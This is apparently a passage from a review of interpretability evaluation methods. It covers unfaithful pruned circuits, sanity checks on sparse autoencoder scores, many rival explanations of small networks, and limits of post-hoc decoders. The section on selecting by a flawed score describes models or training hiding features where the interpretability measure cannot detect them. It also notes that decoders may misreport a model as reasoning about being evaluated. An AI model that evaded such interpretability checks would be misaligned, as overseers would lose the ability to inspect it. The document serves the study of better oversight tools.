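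How tangled a layer looks also depends on how one reads it. In the earlier example, one number stores two features, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is present with probability 0.01, a linear readout, which multiplies h by a constant and adds another, leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout leaves about 1%. Looking at one neuron at a time is a weak way to read a layer, so a low score may partly reflect the method. But the ReLU readout requires already knowing which features to look for, and nobody knows this for a language model.

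### Small circuits

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by Drori, gives the most detailed test of circuit size. It takes the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and replaces the right answers with nonsense ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The pruning algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But because the method can find a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds for real behaviours may also misrepresent them.

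Pruning can make a circuit look complete when it is missing nodes with large effects, because deleting nodes changes what the remaining ones compute. For example, if one node adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3, deleting both leaves the output unchanged. A model with thousands of nodes has an enormous number of such combinations.

Another loophole is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the output. If 100 nodes each push slightly towards the right answer and pruning keeps five, their combined push is 20 times weaker. But pruning also shrinks everything else in the stream, so the rescaling can restore much of it. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

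Some pruned circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head attended back to the name in the full model but spread its attention evenly over all tokens after pruning. The pruned circuit still gave the right answer because the only signals left for the head to copy came from names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning.

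A pruned circuit can do well on the examples used for pruning and still fail on new inputs. In one task, the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit can pass by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

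Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude that sparse training is. The criticism may also apply less strongly to the original experiments, because Gao and colleagues set deleted nodes to their average activation, whereas Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Changing how nodes are deleted can therefore alter the score by about as much as the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models.

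The models would still rank in the same order if the flaw shrank all circuits in the same proportion. Drori suggests checking this by repeating the comparison with a pruning method that also tests faithfulness. A reader of the post proposed deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. The two nodes in the example above would then fail the test, because deleting only one of them changes the output by 3.

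### Written descriptions

A description score measures how well a written description of a neuron or direction predicts where else that neuron or direction will be active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder must learn anything about the network to get high scores. Three of the researchers also wrote the *Sparse Transformer* study, which ranked models by a description score.

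One test compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained on the activations of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, with restricted versions. In the main comparison, each direction in the restricted versions had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
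| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests. The restricted autoencoders do almost as well as the trained ones, so a high score is poor evidence that the directions match the network's own features.

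However, directions that stay "near their random start" can still change more than the phrase suggests. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature it was initially perpendicular to. Fixing the directions completely reduced the share of variance reproduced to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

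In both versions, the autoencoder could still learn when each direction should be active, which is what the descriptions are about. The stricter control for descriptions fixed the encoder, which determines when each direction is active, at random values, and only about 30% of the directions had a description score above 0.7. The description score therefore responds to learning, but it cannot show that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

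Korznikov and colleagues tested the directions autoencoders find against known features, using artificial data. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. A good overall score could therefore reassure an overseer who worries about rare features, even though it provides almost no information about them.

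An even simpler control is to score an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The description scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. They dropped to near chance when the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared. Much of the score therefore seems to come from regularities in the text that random weights preserve.

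The directions did differ. In the random networks they tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature does not score higher for being more abstract, and an explanation such as "fires on the word *dog*" is easier to verify than "fires when the speaker is being evasive".

These controls concern autoencoders rather than the neurons of networks trained to be interpretable, but a similar doubt applies to the sparse transformer with eight active neurons per layer, which had a description score of 0.866. A neuron that can fire only rarely could be easy to describe whatever it has learned. Scoring the same architecture before training would show how much of the gain in score comes from sparsity alone.

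### Many explanations of one network

Even a perfect search for explanations might not settle how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations instead of sampling them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as

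(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The first involves a step that detects whether both inputs are on, and the second does not.

Méloux and colleagues applied the usual criteria in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted, and then for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if changing one of its steps and making the matching change in the network always produced the same output in both. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 ways of locating them in the network. Most of these explanations contradict each other about which steps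 the network takes or where it takes them.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Rival explanations arise unusually easily for XOR because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to four gates. Language models handle far more varied inputs, which may rule out many more explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

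A network at a minimum can therefore have a short explanation without working in a simple way. The shortest of thousands of valid explanations may be short because the search had so many to choose from. Widening a network adds candidates, so its smallest circuit could shrink even if its workings became no clearer. This might explain some of the advantage that Gao and colleagues found for larger models.

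One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to require only that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, not that it is the one true explanation. One minimum would then be more interpretable than another if its explanations gave better predictions at the same length. Explanations have to be tested on inputs unlike those used to find them, since Drori's shortcut circuits predicted the model's behaviour well but failed when both names had the same gender.

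### Selecting on a flawed score

A flaw in a measure does more harm when someone uses the measure to choose a network. Suppose a developer trains ten models with equal loss, and each model's score is its true interpretability plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top scorer is about 2.2 above the mean, but only half of that difference is true interpretability. Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile in this case.

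Choosing the model with the highest interpretability score stops being worthwhile when a few models can exploit the measure. Suppose one model in 1,000 gets 10 extra points because it keeps features where the measure doesn't detect them, as networks with softmax linear units can do with weak signals. A sample of ten models has about a 1% chance of including such a model, but a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one, and it will probably score highest. Training directly on the score selects even more strongly, because gradient descent searches for whatever raises it. A comment on the forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that the optimization pressure then goes into the parts of a network that nobody fully understands, so training gradually removes the ability to interpret it.

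This gives some reason to prefer methods that do not optimise the score. The negative starting biases in the toy decoder changed how neurons began learning, rather than training on the single-feature score. The researchers used the score to check the result and to choose their settings, but choosing among a handful of settings is weak selection. It also helps to hold back some measures for testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging claims about a network's mechanisms on five dimensions, and a network that exploits one measure is less likely to exploit several.

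A broader objection to training for interpretability is that nobody knows what to train for. On this view, the world has a structure of its own, and a trained network reflects it. A designer who asks for sparsity is guessing at that structure, and must also guess what should be sparse, how to measure it and how strongly to enforce it. If the guess is wrong, the network looks like a mess and gives little indication of which detail to change. Random forests illustrate the difficulty, since they consist of readable decision trees but are hard to read as a whole. Similarly, a biologist who spent months making a DNA model interpretable expected one neuron for a known 22-letter motif but found a group of neurons, each active at a single position in it.

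Crude guesses have already helped, which is the strongest argument against the view that a designer must get nearly every detail right before seeing any benefit. Sparse autoencoders assume little more than that few features are present at once, yet their directions seem easier to understand than neurons. Also requiring sparse connections made circuits simpler still, so further constraints might bring further gains.

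The controls weaken this reply but do not refute it. Near-random directions get similar description scores, and pruning can find small circuits for nonsense. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights without pruning, and a sparse model still had about six times as many reliably interpretable weights as a dense one. The loss can also provide some of the missing feedback. A constraint that matches the structure of the task should make learning easier, as it seemed to in the absolute-value experiment, where the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. A constraint that raises the loss may be a wrong guess about that structure, or it may just need a wider network.

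### Decoding after training

If people can decode a polysemantic network after training, they don't need to choose among minima. Lipton sees an advantage in explanations produced afterwards because the model loses no performance. Such explanations meet the strictest meaning of "no cost", since they leave the network unchanged. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a developer of weight-sparse training, calls the need to train a new model a downside of the method, accepted because the circuits are so clean.

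In theory, a suitable nonlinear decoder can read features back from superposition if only a few are present at once. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. The other three types recovered almost none, but still reproduced about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to establish that an autoencoder has recovered the features.

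In the same study, the best autoencoders for a real language model reproduced about 85% of the variance in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The share of the model's performance they preserve may be higher or lower, because some of the missing 15% may hardly affect the output and some may matter a great deal. Loss recovered measures this share more closely. It compares the rise in loss from replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction to the rise from replacing them with zeros.

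That measure can also make the decoder look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.81, substituting zeros raises it to 12.81, and substituting the decoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.13. The decoder has recovered about 97% of the loss, but the remaining increase of 0.32 is about as large as the difference in loss between the ParityTransformers with 1.3 billion and 203 million parameters. People who understood the model with the reconstruction in place would therefore understand something that performs like a much smaller model. Replacing several layers can also cause the errors to accumulate.

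Some newer decoders answer questions about activations in ordinary language. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that these decoders may report that a model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when its activations contain no such reasoning. It also warns that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the answer. The decoders can still be useful if people check their answers against the model's behaviour.

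An interpretable minimum avoids this problem because people can read the neurons and weights that produce the output, rather than a reconstruction. This helps most with rare features, which contribute little to the variance and which all four types of autoencoder mostly missed. This advantage disappears if training for interpretability makes the network drop those features, or if people rely on a pruned circuit that leaves them out.
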